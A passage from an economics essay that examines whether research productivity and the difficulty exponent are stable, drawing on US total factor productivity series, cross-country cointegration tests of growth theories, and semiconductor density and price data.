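Philippon finds a single break in the long American series, around 1930, and links it to the large-scale use of electricity. Jones and colleagues set TFP in 1890 to 1 and find that the yearly gain is about 0.02 until the 1930s, rises to about 0.07 by 1950 and stays near that level. Robert Solow had already noticed a change of pace around 1930 in his 1957 article, which introduced the modern measurement of TFP. In the research equation, part of this rise reflects growing effort. The rest looks like a jump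 in θ, because a lasting increase in the size of the gains does not require a change in how difficulty responds to A.

Jones and colleagues also compare the two models formally. They start in 1890 with a 90% weight on percentage growth and update it according to how well each model forecasts TFP ten years ahead. The evidence is inconclusive until about 1960, partly because the break of the 1930s looks like acceleration. From the 1980s on, nearly all the weight is on constant gains, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The constant-gains model still does better when the percentage model's growth rate can drift from year to year. When the constant-gains model allows two breaks, the estimated gains are roughly stable after the late 1930s.

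Constant gains are meant as a useful approximation, and the data could not rule out a model in which the gains grow slowly. The test rejects strong upward curvature but does not prove that the path is straight.

### What constant gains imply for β

Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole, which means a β of about 1. This is consistent with the published estimate of 3.1 because the two figures are answers to different questions.

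As with the fixed team of crop breeders, constant gains mean a β of exactly 1 only if effort is constant too. If effort is rising, β is larger:

β = 1 + λ × (change in log S) / (change in log A)

A β of 1 therefore requires either constant effort or a λ of zero. Philippon recognises that if the number of researchers grows with the population, the simplest version of the additive model predicts growing gains. One way to resolve this is to assume that the range of products also grows, as Peretto and Howitt did. The growth theorist Alwyn Young also proposed this idea in 1998.

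With λ = 1 and the effort series of Bloom and colleagues, the formula gives a β of 3.6 between the 1930s and the 1980s and 3.2 between the 1980s and the 2000s. With λ = 1/2, it gives 2.3 and 2.1. Most of the apparent change in β therefore disappears when a fitted trend replaces the noisy decade averages.

That is the best evidence for a stable exponent in the aggregate series, though it depends heavily on the trend. By Philippon's own averages, the yearly gain was 0.023 from 1947 to 1990 and 0.027 from 1991 to 2019. If the gain rose by that much, β for the last era falls from 3.2 to 2.5.

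Philippon also mentions a model in which the exponent β is not constant. Researchers add to a stock of knowledge, and TFP is the logarithm of that stock. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, so does knowledge, and TFP rises by a constant amount each year. The local value of β is 1 + A, where A is TFP in the model's units, so each advance makes the next one harder by a larger percentage than the previous advance did. Linear growth in TFP is therefore consistent with a steadily rising β, as long as research effort grows at a constant rate.

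The growth of American research effort fell by about half after the 1980s. Under the logarithmic model, the yearly gain in TFP should eventually have fallen by about half too, but it held steady or rose slightly. A constant β of 3.5 with λ = 1 predicts that the gain would fall by less than a tenth between 1985 and 2007, which is hard to distinguish from no decline. The comparison favours the constant exponent, but only mildly, because the logarithmic model takes decades to adjust and the American effort series leaves out foreign researchers.

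Philippon has an argument against a very low β that does not depend on any effort series. Suppose the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. If growth is exponential (β = 0), every later advance builds proportionally on the early start, so TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high. If TFP instead grows by constant amounts, it would be about 10% higher. Philippon reasonably finds it implausible that electrifying twenty years sooner would have doubled present American income.

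### Europe and Japan

Outside the United States, some slowdowns remain even when the benchmark is a constant yearly gain in TFP. The table shows Philippon's estimates of the average yearly gain, in units of US TFP in 1947.

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |

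Philippon split the sample in 1991 because the euro area's TFP was then at its peak relative to America's. Choosing the break date after looking at the data exaggerates the contrast. The falls in the euro area and Japan are still very large, and Philippon judges that the end of post-war catch-up would not fully explain them.

The differences between countries are weak evidence about the exponent β. Companies in Denmark, Germany and Japan can all draw on much the same world knowledge. If new ideas had suddenly become much harder to find around 1991, Denmark, Sweden and the United States should have slowed as well. The difference suggests national causes, such as how quickly firms adopt new methods or how easily workers and capital move to better uses. TFP combines all of these effects. Erdil and colleagues cite a growth model that treats misallocated resources separately and so attributes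 less of measured TFP growth to ideas. In the American data, too, a one-off improvement in the use of talent would raise measured research productivity while it was under way and lower it once it was complete, without any change in β.

### Could the years 2024 to 2026 show a break?

Three years of data provide very little evidence about a trend. Philippon's straight line implies that American TFP should now be growing about 0.8% a year. With the post-war volatility of 1.5 points, a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so growth from 2024 to 2026 would have to average more than 2.5% a year to differ significantly from that trend. Growth of 2%, more than double the expected rate, would still be within the normal range. Growth at double the expected rate would have to last about twelve years to be statistically significant, or somewhat fewer if volatility stays as low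 as it has generally been since 1980.

A few good years can easily mislead. The boom around 2000 briefly moved the model comparison of Jones and colleagues back towards percentage growth, but the following decade reversed the shift. Official forecasters made a similar mistake from 2017 to 2021, when the President's Council of Economic Advisers published productivity forecasts well above both the additive trend and the median private forecast.

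A change in β would be even harder to detect than a change in growth. Suppose β had halved from 3 to 1.5 at the start of 2024, with no jump in research productivity at that moment and effort still growing 2.4% a year. By the end of 2026, TFP growth would have risen from 0.84% to about 0.87%. A 50% jump in θ would immediately lift growth to 1.26%, but even that would not stand out in three years of data. Any surge large enough to see that soon is therefore much more likely to come from θ or the business cycle than from a fall in β.

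## Statistical tests of the research equation across countries and eras

The American series on TFP and research effort is too short and noisy to show whether β has changed. Data from more countries and longer periods might show this, and economists have published well over a dozen statistical tests of the research equation on such data since the early 2000s. Most of these economists wanted to choose between two theories of growth that both assume constant exponents, so they tested whether β is zero. Only a few tested whether anything in the equation has changed.

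### Two explanations for the same decline

In semi-endogenous growth theory, Charles Jones's 1995 model, β is above zero and steady growth requires ever more researchers. Population growth ultimately determines the growth rate, because it limits how fast the research workforce can expand.

The Schumpeterian growth models of Peretto, Howitt and others keep Romer's β of zero but spread researchers over a growing number of products. In these models, growth stays constant as long as research effort keeps pace with the size of the economy.

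One equation covers both theories:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (S / Q^d)^λ

Here Q is the number of products, and the dilution exponent d measures how much spreading research across products weakens it. Semi-endogenous theory sets d = 0 and β above zero, while Schumpeterian theory sets d = 1 and β = 0. In a hybrid model that Jones described in 1999, β is above zero and d lies between 0 and 1.

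If the Schumpeterian theory is right, the usual estimates of β reflect growth in the number of products, Q, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. With λ = 1, research productivity equals θ/Q, so the period estimate is the growth rate of Q divided by the growth rate of TFP, A. Suppose the number of products grows 3% a year and TFP grows 1.5%. The period estimate is 2, although the true β is zero. If product growth later slows to 1.5% and TFP growth holds steady, the estimate drops to 1, even though discovery has not become easier. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell within single crops and within chips, which counts against this theory in its pure form but does not rule out some dilution in the national totals.

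### What should move together

TFP and research effort both rise for decades, and any two rising series look closely related in an ordinary regression, so economists test for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each can drift anywhere but some fixed weighted difference between them keeps returning to the same level. For example, the price of wheat in either Chicago or New York may double over twenty years, but the gap between the two prices cannot stay far above the cost of transport.

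In most data, TFP growth fluctuates around a stable average. Semi-endogenous theory then requires λ × log S − β × log A to be stable as well, which means that log A and log S are cointegrated:

log A = constant + r × log S

The slope is the returns ratio r, the quantity the American data can identify best. Schumpeterian theory instead requires research effort and the number of products to move one for one. Since the number of products grows with the economy, the share of GDP or the workforce devoted to research should have no trend.

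Herzer (2020) points out in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* that the research share is constant in steady growth under semi-endogenous theory as well as Schumpeterian theory. A trendless share is therefore not enough to reject semi-endogenous theory in favour of Schumpeterian theory. An economist must also show that TFP and research effort are not cointegrated.

### The case for Schumpeterian growth

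The best-known test is Ha and Howitt's *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2006; journal version 2007). They used American data from 1950 to 2000 and counted scientists and engineers doing research, both in the United States and in five large economies together. The growth rate of each count fell more than threefold after 1953, while TFP growth had no trend. But research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000.

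The formal tests also supported the Schumpeterian model. Ha and Howitt found no cointegration between TFP and any of three measures of research effort, whereas all seven of their measures of research relative to the size of the economy appeared stable. They also fitted both models to the early part of the sample and forecast the rest. Across twelve of these forecasts, the semi-endogenous model's average error was about twice the Schumpeterian model's, because it predicted a slowdown that had not happened by 2000. Ending the sample in 2000 favoured the Schumpeterian model, since American TFP growth slowed a few years later.

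Ha and Howitt do not regard the cointegration result as decisive, because failing to find a relation does not show that none exists. They accept that the whole half-century may have been a transition, but add that a transition that long would make the theory untestable and of little use for policy.

The research equation implies lags of that length. When TFP deviates from its long-run relation with research effort, the gap closes each year by a fraction equal to β times the growth rate of A. With β = 3 and growth of 1.5%, that is 4.5% a year, so half the gap remains after 15 years. Because this adjustment is so slow, a fifty-year sample is unlikely to reveal the long-run relation.

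Their fitted values also show that the data determine β only weakly. The best fit to the full sample implied a β of 5.9, but when they required the fitted path to match the actual TFP levels in 1953 and 2000, the best β was zero.

*Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Madsen, 2008) extended the tests to other countries. According to Herzer, the data covered 21 OECD countries from 1965 to 2004 and 14 of them from 1900, with separate series for five countries, two of which began in 1870. Research effort and the size of the economy moved together, though not always one for one, but the evidence that TFP moved with research effort was weak. *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications* (Saunoris and Payne, 2011) also found support for Schumpeterian theory, using American data from 1960 to 2007.

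Of the 17 studies that Herzer reviews, nine support Schumpeterian growth, three support the hybrid model, and one supports semi-endogenous growth. Another gives evidence against semi-endogenous growth without supporting Schumpeterian growth, and the results of the remaining three fit none of the models.

### The case for a β above zero

Herzer argues that much of this support is an artefact of data and method. One example is the share of Americans working in research, which roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. A standard test classifies this series as stable if it allows the past to influence the present for only one year, as the usual selection rules recommend, but not if it allows four years. This choice matters a great deal because the stability of the research share is half of the Schumpeterian case.

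Other criticisms concern how the studies measure research. Several studies interpolated across long gaps in their series, and the resulting errors can hide a real link between research and TFP. Many deflated research spending with a general price index, which does not follow researchers' wages.

Herzer's own test uses counts of researchers, without interpolation, for the United States from 1981 to 2014 and for 19 other OECD countries over periods of at least 20 years. TFP and the number of researchers were cointegrated in both samples, while researchers and total employment were not. The slope r was 0.37 for the United States and 0.17 for the other countries. With λ = 1, these slopes correspond to a β of 2.7 and about 6. The American figure is close to the published 3.1.

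Herzer also reports separate exponents for the United States, a φ of 0.66 (or β of 0.34) and a λ of 0.13. These are less reliable than the estimate of r because they depend on an extra step, which interprets how fast TFP returns to its long-run relation with research effort. TFP closes about 34% of the gap each year, and Herzer treats that speed as β. In the research equation, however, the speed is β times the growth rate of A. At 1.5% growth, a speed of 34% would imply an implausible β above 20. The rapid return more likely reflects TFP recovering from recessions.

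The longest recent American sample supports the same conclusion as Herzer's. In *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, Kruse-Andersen (2023) tested a model that contains both theories as special cases on data from 1953 to 2018. The results count against Schumpeterian growth and are consistently compatible with fishing out (a β above 1). A 2017 working-paper version reached the same conclusion about the theories with data ending in 2014.

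### Tests that allow the relation to change

Repeating a test on part of the sample is a crude way to look for change. Ha and Howitt reran their cointegration tests on samples starting in 1965, 1970 and 1975, and still found no link between TFP and research effort. The last sample covers only 26 years, so failing to find a slow-moving relation in it is weak evidence that none existed.

Madsen, James Ang and Rajabrata Banerjee studied a much longer record, for Britain from 1620 to 2006, using patents to measure research effort. They estimated the relation for the whole period and for sub-periods. According to Herzer, they found up to four cointegrating relations among their variables, depending on the period and the test. They took this as evidence against semi-endogenous theory, which in their view allows only one. Herzer replies that the theory allows several in steady growth. The instability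 is also hard to interpret as a change in β, because a patent in 1650 is unlikely to represent the same amount of research as one in 1950.

Saunoris (2013), in *An empirical note on structural breaks in the U.S. R & D production function*, extended the tests of Ha and Howitt and of Madsen to allow for structural breaks. Saunoris found that the American research equation shifted over time, but the evidence still favoured Schumpeterian theory. That theory fixes β at zero, so if it holds on both sides of a break, the shift must lie in θ, in λ or in the link between research and the number of products. The result is therefore evidence against a single unchanging research equation, but not evidence that β changed.

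Even in semi-endogenous theory, the long-run relation between log A and log S can shift without a change in β. A jump in θ changes the constant in this relation, not the slope, but the effect is gradual. With β = 3 and growth of 1.5%, a 50% rise in θ eventually makes TFP 14% higher for a given research effort, but half of that gain takes about 13 years to arrive. In a short sample, this gradual increase looks much like a steeper slope.

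Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues applied new structural-change tests to the choice between growth theories in *Neoclassical, semi-endogenous or endogenous growth theory?* (2012). They published *Characterizing Economic Growth Paths Based on New Structural Change Tests* in 2014. A break in an economy's growth path can help distinguish the theories. A permanent rise in growth from a larger research share supports Schumpeterian theory, while a temporary rise supports semi-endogenous theory. However, we cannot tell from a break alone whether β, θ or research effort changed.

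The most direct evidence for stability comes from Herzer. The break tests described earlier do not apply to variables that trend upwards, so Herzer tested the American r with another of Hansen's tests, which checks the stability of cointegrated series. The p-values were 0.69 and 0.39 under two estimation methods, so there was no sign of instability.

A rough calculation suggests that Herzer's data could reveal a change in r of about 0.09, or a quarter of its value. The reported standard error of r is 0.012. Splitting the sample in the middle leaves each half with half the years and about half the range of log S, which raises the standard error in each half to about 0.034. The 0.09 is the difference between the two slopes that would pass the usual threshold for a break at a known date. This test would be much more sensitive than the one based on Erdil and colleagues' estimates, but standard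 errors from some thirty observations of trending data tend to be too small.

A more serious limitation is that the sample begins in 1981. In the decade averages for the United States, β appears to fall in the 1980s, so the test has almost no data from before the change for comparison.

In Ha and Howitt's data, which run to 2000, the slope of TFP on the number of researchers in the five economies is 0.26. They define TFP so that it grows about 1.5 times as fast as in Herzer's data, so their slope is roughly 0.18 in Herzer's units, compared with Herzer's slope of 0.37 for 1981 to 2014. If the two slopes are comparable and λ = 1, β fell from 5.7 to 2.7, a fall similar to the one in the decade averages.

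The comparison exaggerates the change, perhaps by a lot. One slope uses researchers in five countries, while the other uses only American researchers. Growth in American research effort also slowed, which can push the estimated slope above the true r for decades even if β is constant.

### Averages across studies and countries

Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of the feedback exponent φ in a meta-analysis. The average was slightly below one, which implies a small, positive β. In an earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (2017), the confidence interval extended above one, so that evidence could not exclude a β of zero.

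The influences they single out concern data and method rather than era. Estimates of φ are higher when a study accounts for foreign knowledge, and lower when it covers only rich countries or measures existing knowledge by something other than patents. It is therefore risky to treat a difference between old and new studies' estimates as evidence that φ itself has changed.

Estimates of the crowding exponent λ vary even more. They average about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias, but range from below 0.04 to above 1 in the studies that Herzer reviews. At an r of 0.25, a λ of 0.2 implies a β of 0.8, compared with 4 for a λ of 1.

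Estimates also differ widely between countries. *Scale, Efficiency, and the Geography of Knowledge Production* (2026) measures output by scientific publications and finds an average φ of 0.76, or a β of 0.24. Türkiye has a φ of 3.23, while the values for the United States and Japan are small or negative. This could mean that β rises as a country's stock of knowledge grows, in which case the exponent would not be constant. But a country that is catching up can build on foreign science, and the estimate then attributes what it learned abroad to its own past publications. The paper is also inconsistent about the leading countries, since it elsewhere attributes a φ of one or more to the most scientifically advanced economies.

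### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Data | Measure of research | Measure of products or size | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt | United States, 1950–2000 | Researchers, spending | Employment, GDP | Schumpeterian |
| Madsen | OECD countries, some from 1870 | Patents, spending | Trademarks, employment, GDP | Schumpeterian |
| Saunoris and Payne | United States, 1960–2007 | Spending | GDP, adjusted employment | Schumpeterian |
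| Herzer | United States, 1981–2014, and 19 OECD countries | Researchers | Employment | Semi-endogenous |
| Kruse-Andersen | United States, 1953–2018 | Research intensity | Employment | Semi-endogenous and others with β above zero |

Nobody has a direct count of the products in an economy, so every test uses a substitute, and the choice can determine the result. If the substitute is GDP, Schumpeterian theory requires research to take a stable share of spending, which the American data roughly show. If it is employment, the theory requires a stable share of workers in research, but that share has risen for decades. The result also depends on what counts as research. When Ha and Howitt left out defence and space projects, which made up more than half of American research in some years, the spending share rose steadily too. They concede that the trends would then fit semi-endogenous theory better,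 although their cointegration tests still favoured Schumpeterian theory.

Herzer's result is sensitive in the same way. When Herzer replaced the number of researchers with research spending, deflated by the general price level, the data supported neither theory.

Patents introduce a different bias. Many studies regress new patents on the stock of past patents, which is a running total of the same series, adjusted for ageing. If new patents grow at a steady rate, the stock grows at the same rate, and the regression can produce a φ near one regardless of how hard research really is. Patents have also grown faster than productivity. Herzer calculates that if the American patent stock measured knowledge properly, output per worker would have grown 4.3% a year between 1980 and 2014, but it grew 1.6%.

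In *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, Abdih and Joutz (2006) distinguish knowledge from TFP. They find two long-run relations, one for the production of knowledge and another linking the stock of knowledge to TFP. The distinction helps explain why patent studies find a β near zero while TFP studies find one near 3. If a 1% rise in knowledge raises TFP by only 0.1%, a β of 0.3 measured against knowledge becomes a β of 3 measured against TFP. If the link between knowledge and TFP weakened over time, the β measured against TFP would rise even with no change in the β measured against knowledge.

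Economists can also disagree about what the same results mean. In *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory*, Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya (2014) studied ten manufacturing industries in six countries from 1979 to 2001. According to Herzer, they claimed strong support for semi-endogenous growth, but Herzer finds that some of their coefficients have the wrong sign for that theory and counts the study as evidence for none of the models.

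Older tests on US data favour Schumpeterian theory, while newer ones favour semi-endogenous theory. This probably reflects differences in models and measurements more than a change in how research worked after about 2000. Kruse-Andersen's sample includes nearly all the years that Ha and Howitt studied, and 18 more, yet the results count against the Schumpeterian theory that Ha and Howitt preferred.

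## Semiconductors and Moore's law

Computer chips should be a good place to test whether β is stable, because they avoid two problems of the national data. They are a single product, so economists do not have to guess how many product lines the researchers are working on. They have also improved so much that measurement errors matter far less. The logarithm of the number of transistors on a chip rose by about 15 between 1971 and 2014, while the logarithm of American TFP rose by about 1.2 over 80 years. An error in the final growth rate that adds 0.2 to β for TFP would add only about 0.015 for chips. Even in one decade, the logarithm for chips rises nearly three times as much as the logarithm of TFP does over its whole series.

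Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted a doubling every year in 1965 and changed this to every two years in 1975 (Zhang 2022, *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*). A doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next.

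To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world, then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, effort rose by a factor of 18 from 1971 to 2014. Since they take growth in transistor counts to be constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, which gives their β of 0.2.

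Research productivity halves every ten years despite this low β, because effort has grown so fast. Bloom and colleagues attribute that growth to rising demand for computing, which made it worthwhile for firms to keep hiring even as returns fell.

### A growth rate fixed in advance

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew 35% a year for all 43 years, rather than measuring growth in each period, because the counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. This is a cautious choice for their own question, since any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall in research productivity larger.

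However, assuming that A always grows 35% a year removes half of the evidence needed to test stability, because β in any period is then just the growth rate of effort divided by 35%. The estimate would change with research budgets but not with a real slowdown in chip progress.

Figures from the blog Nintil's 2020 reworking of the same data show how large this effect could be. The research effort of the equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 10.5% a year. If the whole industry followed that path from 1995, its effort must have grown only 3.8% a year before then to end up with an 18-fold rise by 2014. The estimate of β would then jump from 0.11 to 0.30 in 1995, even though the calculation used no information about the chips themselves. TSMC was a young company in 1995, so the industry's actual path was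 probably smoother, but a smooth path would not be evidence of a stable exponent either.

### Whose research counts

The size of the decline also depends on which research one includes. The table shows the alternatives Bloom and colleagues tried for 1971 to 2014 and the β each implies if transistor counts grew 35% a year.

| Research included | Fall in research productivity | Decline rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|
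| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Narrow, less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 |
| Broad, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

The narrow measure weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Intel was still a chip company in 2010, so the narrow measure probably leaves out much of its recent work on chip design. The broad measure counts all spending by specialist chip firms and uses patents only to divide the budgets of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba.

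The Intel figure is the least informative about how much harder research has become, because the 347-fold decline in its research productivity partly reflects a start-up growing into the industry's largest research spender. In 1971 Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research and could build on what larger companies had already discovered.

The main estimate changed a great deal as the records improved. In a draft from January 2017, Bloom and colleagues reported a 78-fold rise in effort, with alternative estimates from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. They then used patent data to add the chip research of large firms such as IBM. Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7% to 0.4%, which implies a total nearly seven times larger if Intel's own figure stayed the same. The implied β fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Omitting early research can therefore inflate β by about half, even when economists look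 for that research carefully.

Nintil questioned whether research spending by firms as different as Intel and Broadcom should be added together, since some of them may never have made a chip that appears on the Moore's law chart. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Nintil suggested that some companies may have become worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. But AMD could learn from Intel's lead, and it came to rely on TSMC for manufacturing, so its own budget understates the research behind its chips. After regrouping the firms, Nintil concluded that the original finding holds.

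Nintil also replaced the wage with consumer prices and reported almost the same increase in effort, 8.3-fold. That figure contains an arithmetic error. With the 55.5% inflation Nintil cites, the increase is about tenfold, which raises β for the TSMC group from 0.30 to 0.33.

Clancy (2023) points out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find? A Short Review of the Evidence* that the effective number of researchers also includes spending on equipment and materials. This does not affect β if equipment takes a constant share of the budget, but if laboratories spend a growing share on it, measured effort rises faster than the actual number of researchers.

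Clancy also reports a broader objection from Guzey and Rischel, who argued in a 2021 critique of Bloom and colleagues that progress consists mostly of creating new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses. In their view, falling returns within one technology may therefore be irrelevant. Clancy replies that Bloom and colleagues also find falling research productivity in health and company sales, both of which can benefit from a succession of new technologies. The objection is weaker for the narrower question of whether β is constant for chips, but new technologies matter there too, because chipmakers have changed their methods several times.

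### Six waves of miniaturisation

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) measured what Bloom and colleagues assumed. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using data from Fairchild Semiconductor for the early years and Intel for the later ones. They divided each chip's transistor count by its area, because manufacturers can fit more transistors by making the chip bigger, and chip area doubled about every eight years.

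This correction slows the trend. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 25 months in the later part of the record, but the number per square millimetre doubled only every 33 months, or 25% growth a year. With effort growing 6.8% a year, β rises from 0.19 to 0.27.

Burg and Ausubel found that even this slower exponential trend fits poorly, because the data stay above or below it for years at a time. They got a better fit with a series of six S-shaped curves. In each, density typically grew at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for three or more.

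This pattern makes short-period estimates of β almost meaningless. Suppose density grows tenfold over six years, or 38% a year, then 2% a year for three years, after which the next wave begins. Research effort grows 6.8% a year throughout. The estimate of β depends on which parts of the cycle one compares:

| Periods compared | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Fast growth with the plateau that follows | 2.8 |
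| A plateau with the fast growth that follows | −2.2 |
| One whole wave with the next | 0.26 |

An economist with only the first comparison would conclude that diminishing returns are nearly as severe for chips as for the whole economy. Five years later, the same method would show that ideas were getting easier to find. If growth stopped completely during the plateau, the estimate would be infinite.

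Part of the problem is that the benefits of research arrive over a long period. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers in that same year. Engineers who work during a plateau may be developing the advances behind the next period of growth, in which case their productivity looks close to zero only because the results arrive later.

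Comparing whole waves avoids most of this distortion. The next table uses the dates and levels that Burg and Ausubel estimated, with the same assumed growth in effort of 6.8% a year. A wave counts as finished once it has completed 90% of its rise. The table omits the first wave, which predates the research data. The published level for the last wave lies outside its own margin of error and appears to be a misprint, so the calculation uses the midpoint of that margin.

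| Midpoint of wave | Density at the end (transistors per mm²) | Average growth per year | β compared with previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 350 | 52% | |
| 1980 | 2,800 | 23% | 0.51 |
| 1991 | 31,000 | 24% | 0.27 |
| 1999 | 680,000 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 2008 | 8.9 million | 23% | 0.42 |

Over the full span from the 1972 wave to the 2008 wave, β is 0.31. The estimates for neighbouring waves range from 0.04 to 0.51, but they are sensitive to how the waves are dated. If the 1999 wave ended one year later, the last two estimates would become 0.10 and 0.35. The estimates for neighbouring waves show no trend, and all are well below 1. On this evidence, the exponent for chips has stayed low for forty years, but the data cannot show whether it has stayed at 0.2 or doubled.

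The waves are less certain than the long trend. Burg and Ausubel compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters, and the six-wave model scored better than the two-wave model, which scored better than exponential growth. But the six-wave model has 18 parameters and was fitted to at most 55 yearly observations. They also searched specifically for a steep rise followed by a flat stretch, which made them more likely to find plateaus. The later data come only from Intel, so some plateaus may reflect its product schedule, and an industry-wide series might be smoother.

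If the waves are real, a constant β is only a rough summary. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular technologies, such as silicon-gate transistors (from 1971) and deep-ultraviolet lithography (from the 1990s), which uses lasers to print finer patterns onto the silicon. The local β rose steeply towards the end of each wave, as the technology approached a limit. The next technology then raised θ, the opportunity level, and growth resumed. The average β of about 0.3 depends on both how hard each technology was to improve and how often a new one replaced it.

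### Breaks in chip prices

Economists can also measure progress in chips through prices. A quality-adjusted price index falls when a chip gets cheaper or when a better chip sells for the same price. If a new chip does twice the work of last year's for the same money, the index halves. Economists can then treat A as the inverse of the index.

Chip prices, unlike Bloom and colleagues' transistor counts, have been formally tested for changes in trend. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) found in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* that prices fell faster in the second half of the 1990s and more slowly after 2001. These changes were statistically significant, and both production costs and profit margins contributed to them.

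Aizcorbe and colleagues concluded that the faster fall in costs from the mid-1990s probably reflected faster technological progress. This fits the Intel data, where density grew 40% a year in the wave centred on 1999. But the slower fall in costs after 2001 did not seem to match any slowdown in technology. Calculating β from prices would therefore show a break in 2001 that may have had nothing to do with research.

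Even the speed-up of the 1990s need not mean that β changed. If β was constant at 0.25 and effort grew 6.8% a year, θ would have had to rise by almost 80% between the 1991 and 1999 waves and then fall by about 40% by the 2008 wave. A burst of new opportunities could explain the rise, but the fall is harder to explain because useful inventions do not normally disappear. Faster hiring in the late 1990s or errors in dating the waves could account for part of both changes.

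A later and much larger break in the official figures comes mostly from the way statisticians collected prices. In the US producer price index, microprocessor prices almost stopped falling in the late 2000s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, built an alternative index that estimates how much buyers pay for performance. The two indexes agree closely until 2004 and then diverge. From 2009 to 2013, the alternative index fell 42% a year and the official one only 6%.

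Byrne and colleagues trace the gap to a change in Intel's pricing. The official method tracks each chip's price over time, which works if Intel cuts the price of an old chip when a better one appears. During the 2000s, however, Intel increasingly left the list prices of old chips unchanged and offered better chips alongside them. The official index therefore hardly moved, even though buyers were getting more for their money.

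With continuous compounding, A grew about 54% a year on one index and 6% on the official one. For the same research effort, research productivity is nine times lower on the official index. Someone who used that index would conclude that research became abruptly harder after 2004, although the change was mainly in a price list.

Such errors can also affect estimates for other industries. In a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Kimmel argue that official producer prices miss important quality gains in high-tech manufactured goods. When they correct industry TFP for this, they measure a stronger link between past innovation and later productivity growth.

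### Why density, price and performance disagree

The average price of a single transistor is another measure. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *How Semiconductors Save Consumers Money* (2016), it fell 36% a year from 1996 to 2015, while the average price of a whole chip fell only 2% a year. The table divides the same 6.8% growth in effort by the growth of each measure. The periods differ and the shortcut is exact only when growth is steady, so the values only illustrate how much the choice of measure matters.

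| Measure of A | Period | Growth per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 35% | 0.19 |
| Transistors per mm² (Intel) | 1973–2013 | 25% | 0.27 |
| Transistors per dollar | 1996–2015 | 45% | 0.15 |
| Microprocessor performance per dollar, alternative index | 2009–2013 | 54% | 0.12 |
| Microprocessor performance per dollar, official index | 2009–2013 | 6% | 1.1 |

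Part of the spread in β comes from the choice of measure. Suppose performance doubles twice every time density doubles once. Performance then always grows at twice the rate of density, so research productivity falls by the same proportion on both measures. But the logarithm of A rises twice as much when A stands for performance, so β is half as large. Neither value is more correct, but a forecaster cannot apply a β estimated from one measure to growth in another.

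The breaks occur at different dates because the relation between density and performance has changed. *Neuromorphic engineering* (2024) explains that smaller transistors need less electric charge to switch, so they work faster and give off less heat. For decades, miniaturisation improved chips in several ways at once. That advantage has weakened, and Zhang notes that raising a chip's frequency, the number of steps it performs each second, has become even harder than raising its density. If a doubling of density once brought two doublings of performance and now brings only one, β for performance will eventually double even if β for density is unchanged.

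Manufacturers have also changed their goals. Bloom and colleagues mention a shift from speed towards saving energy, and Clancy cites an essay by Kressel, who argues that overall progress in chips remains robust because energy efficiency and other qualities keep improving. If engineers move from shrinking transistors to saving power, research productivity measured by density falls, even if they are as productive as before. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) uses price, cost and quality indexes together, which makes such a shift easier to notice than it would be with only one of them.

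Price series can also break when competition changes. A chipmaker that loses its strongest rival can keep more of the benefit of each advance as profit, so prices fall more slowly and β appears to rise. For testing whether discovery has become harder, density is the cleanest measure of miniaturisation, while a good performance index comes closer to what buyers value.

### Chips since 2014

The calculation is difficult to extend past 2014 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas that year, and Bloom and colleagues' effort series also ends then. For later chips, Burg and Ausubel had to rely on unofficial estimates, which suggested no significant change in the trend of miniaturisation.

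By the simplest measure, the number of transistors on a chip, Moore's law has not slowed. *Neuromorphic engineering* compares the 2,300 transistors of an early microprocessor with the 200 billion of a modern graphics processor. From 1971 to 2024, the count doubled every 2.0 years on average.

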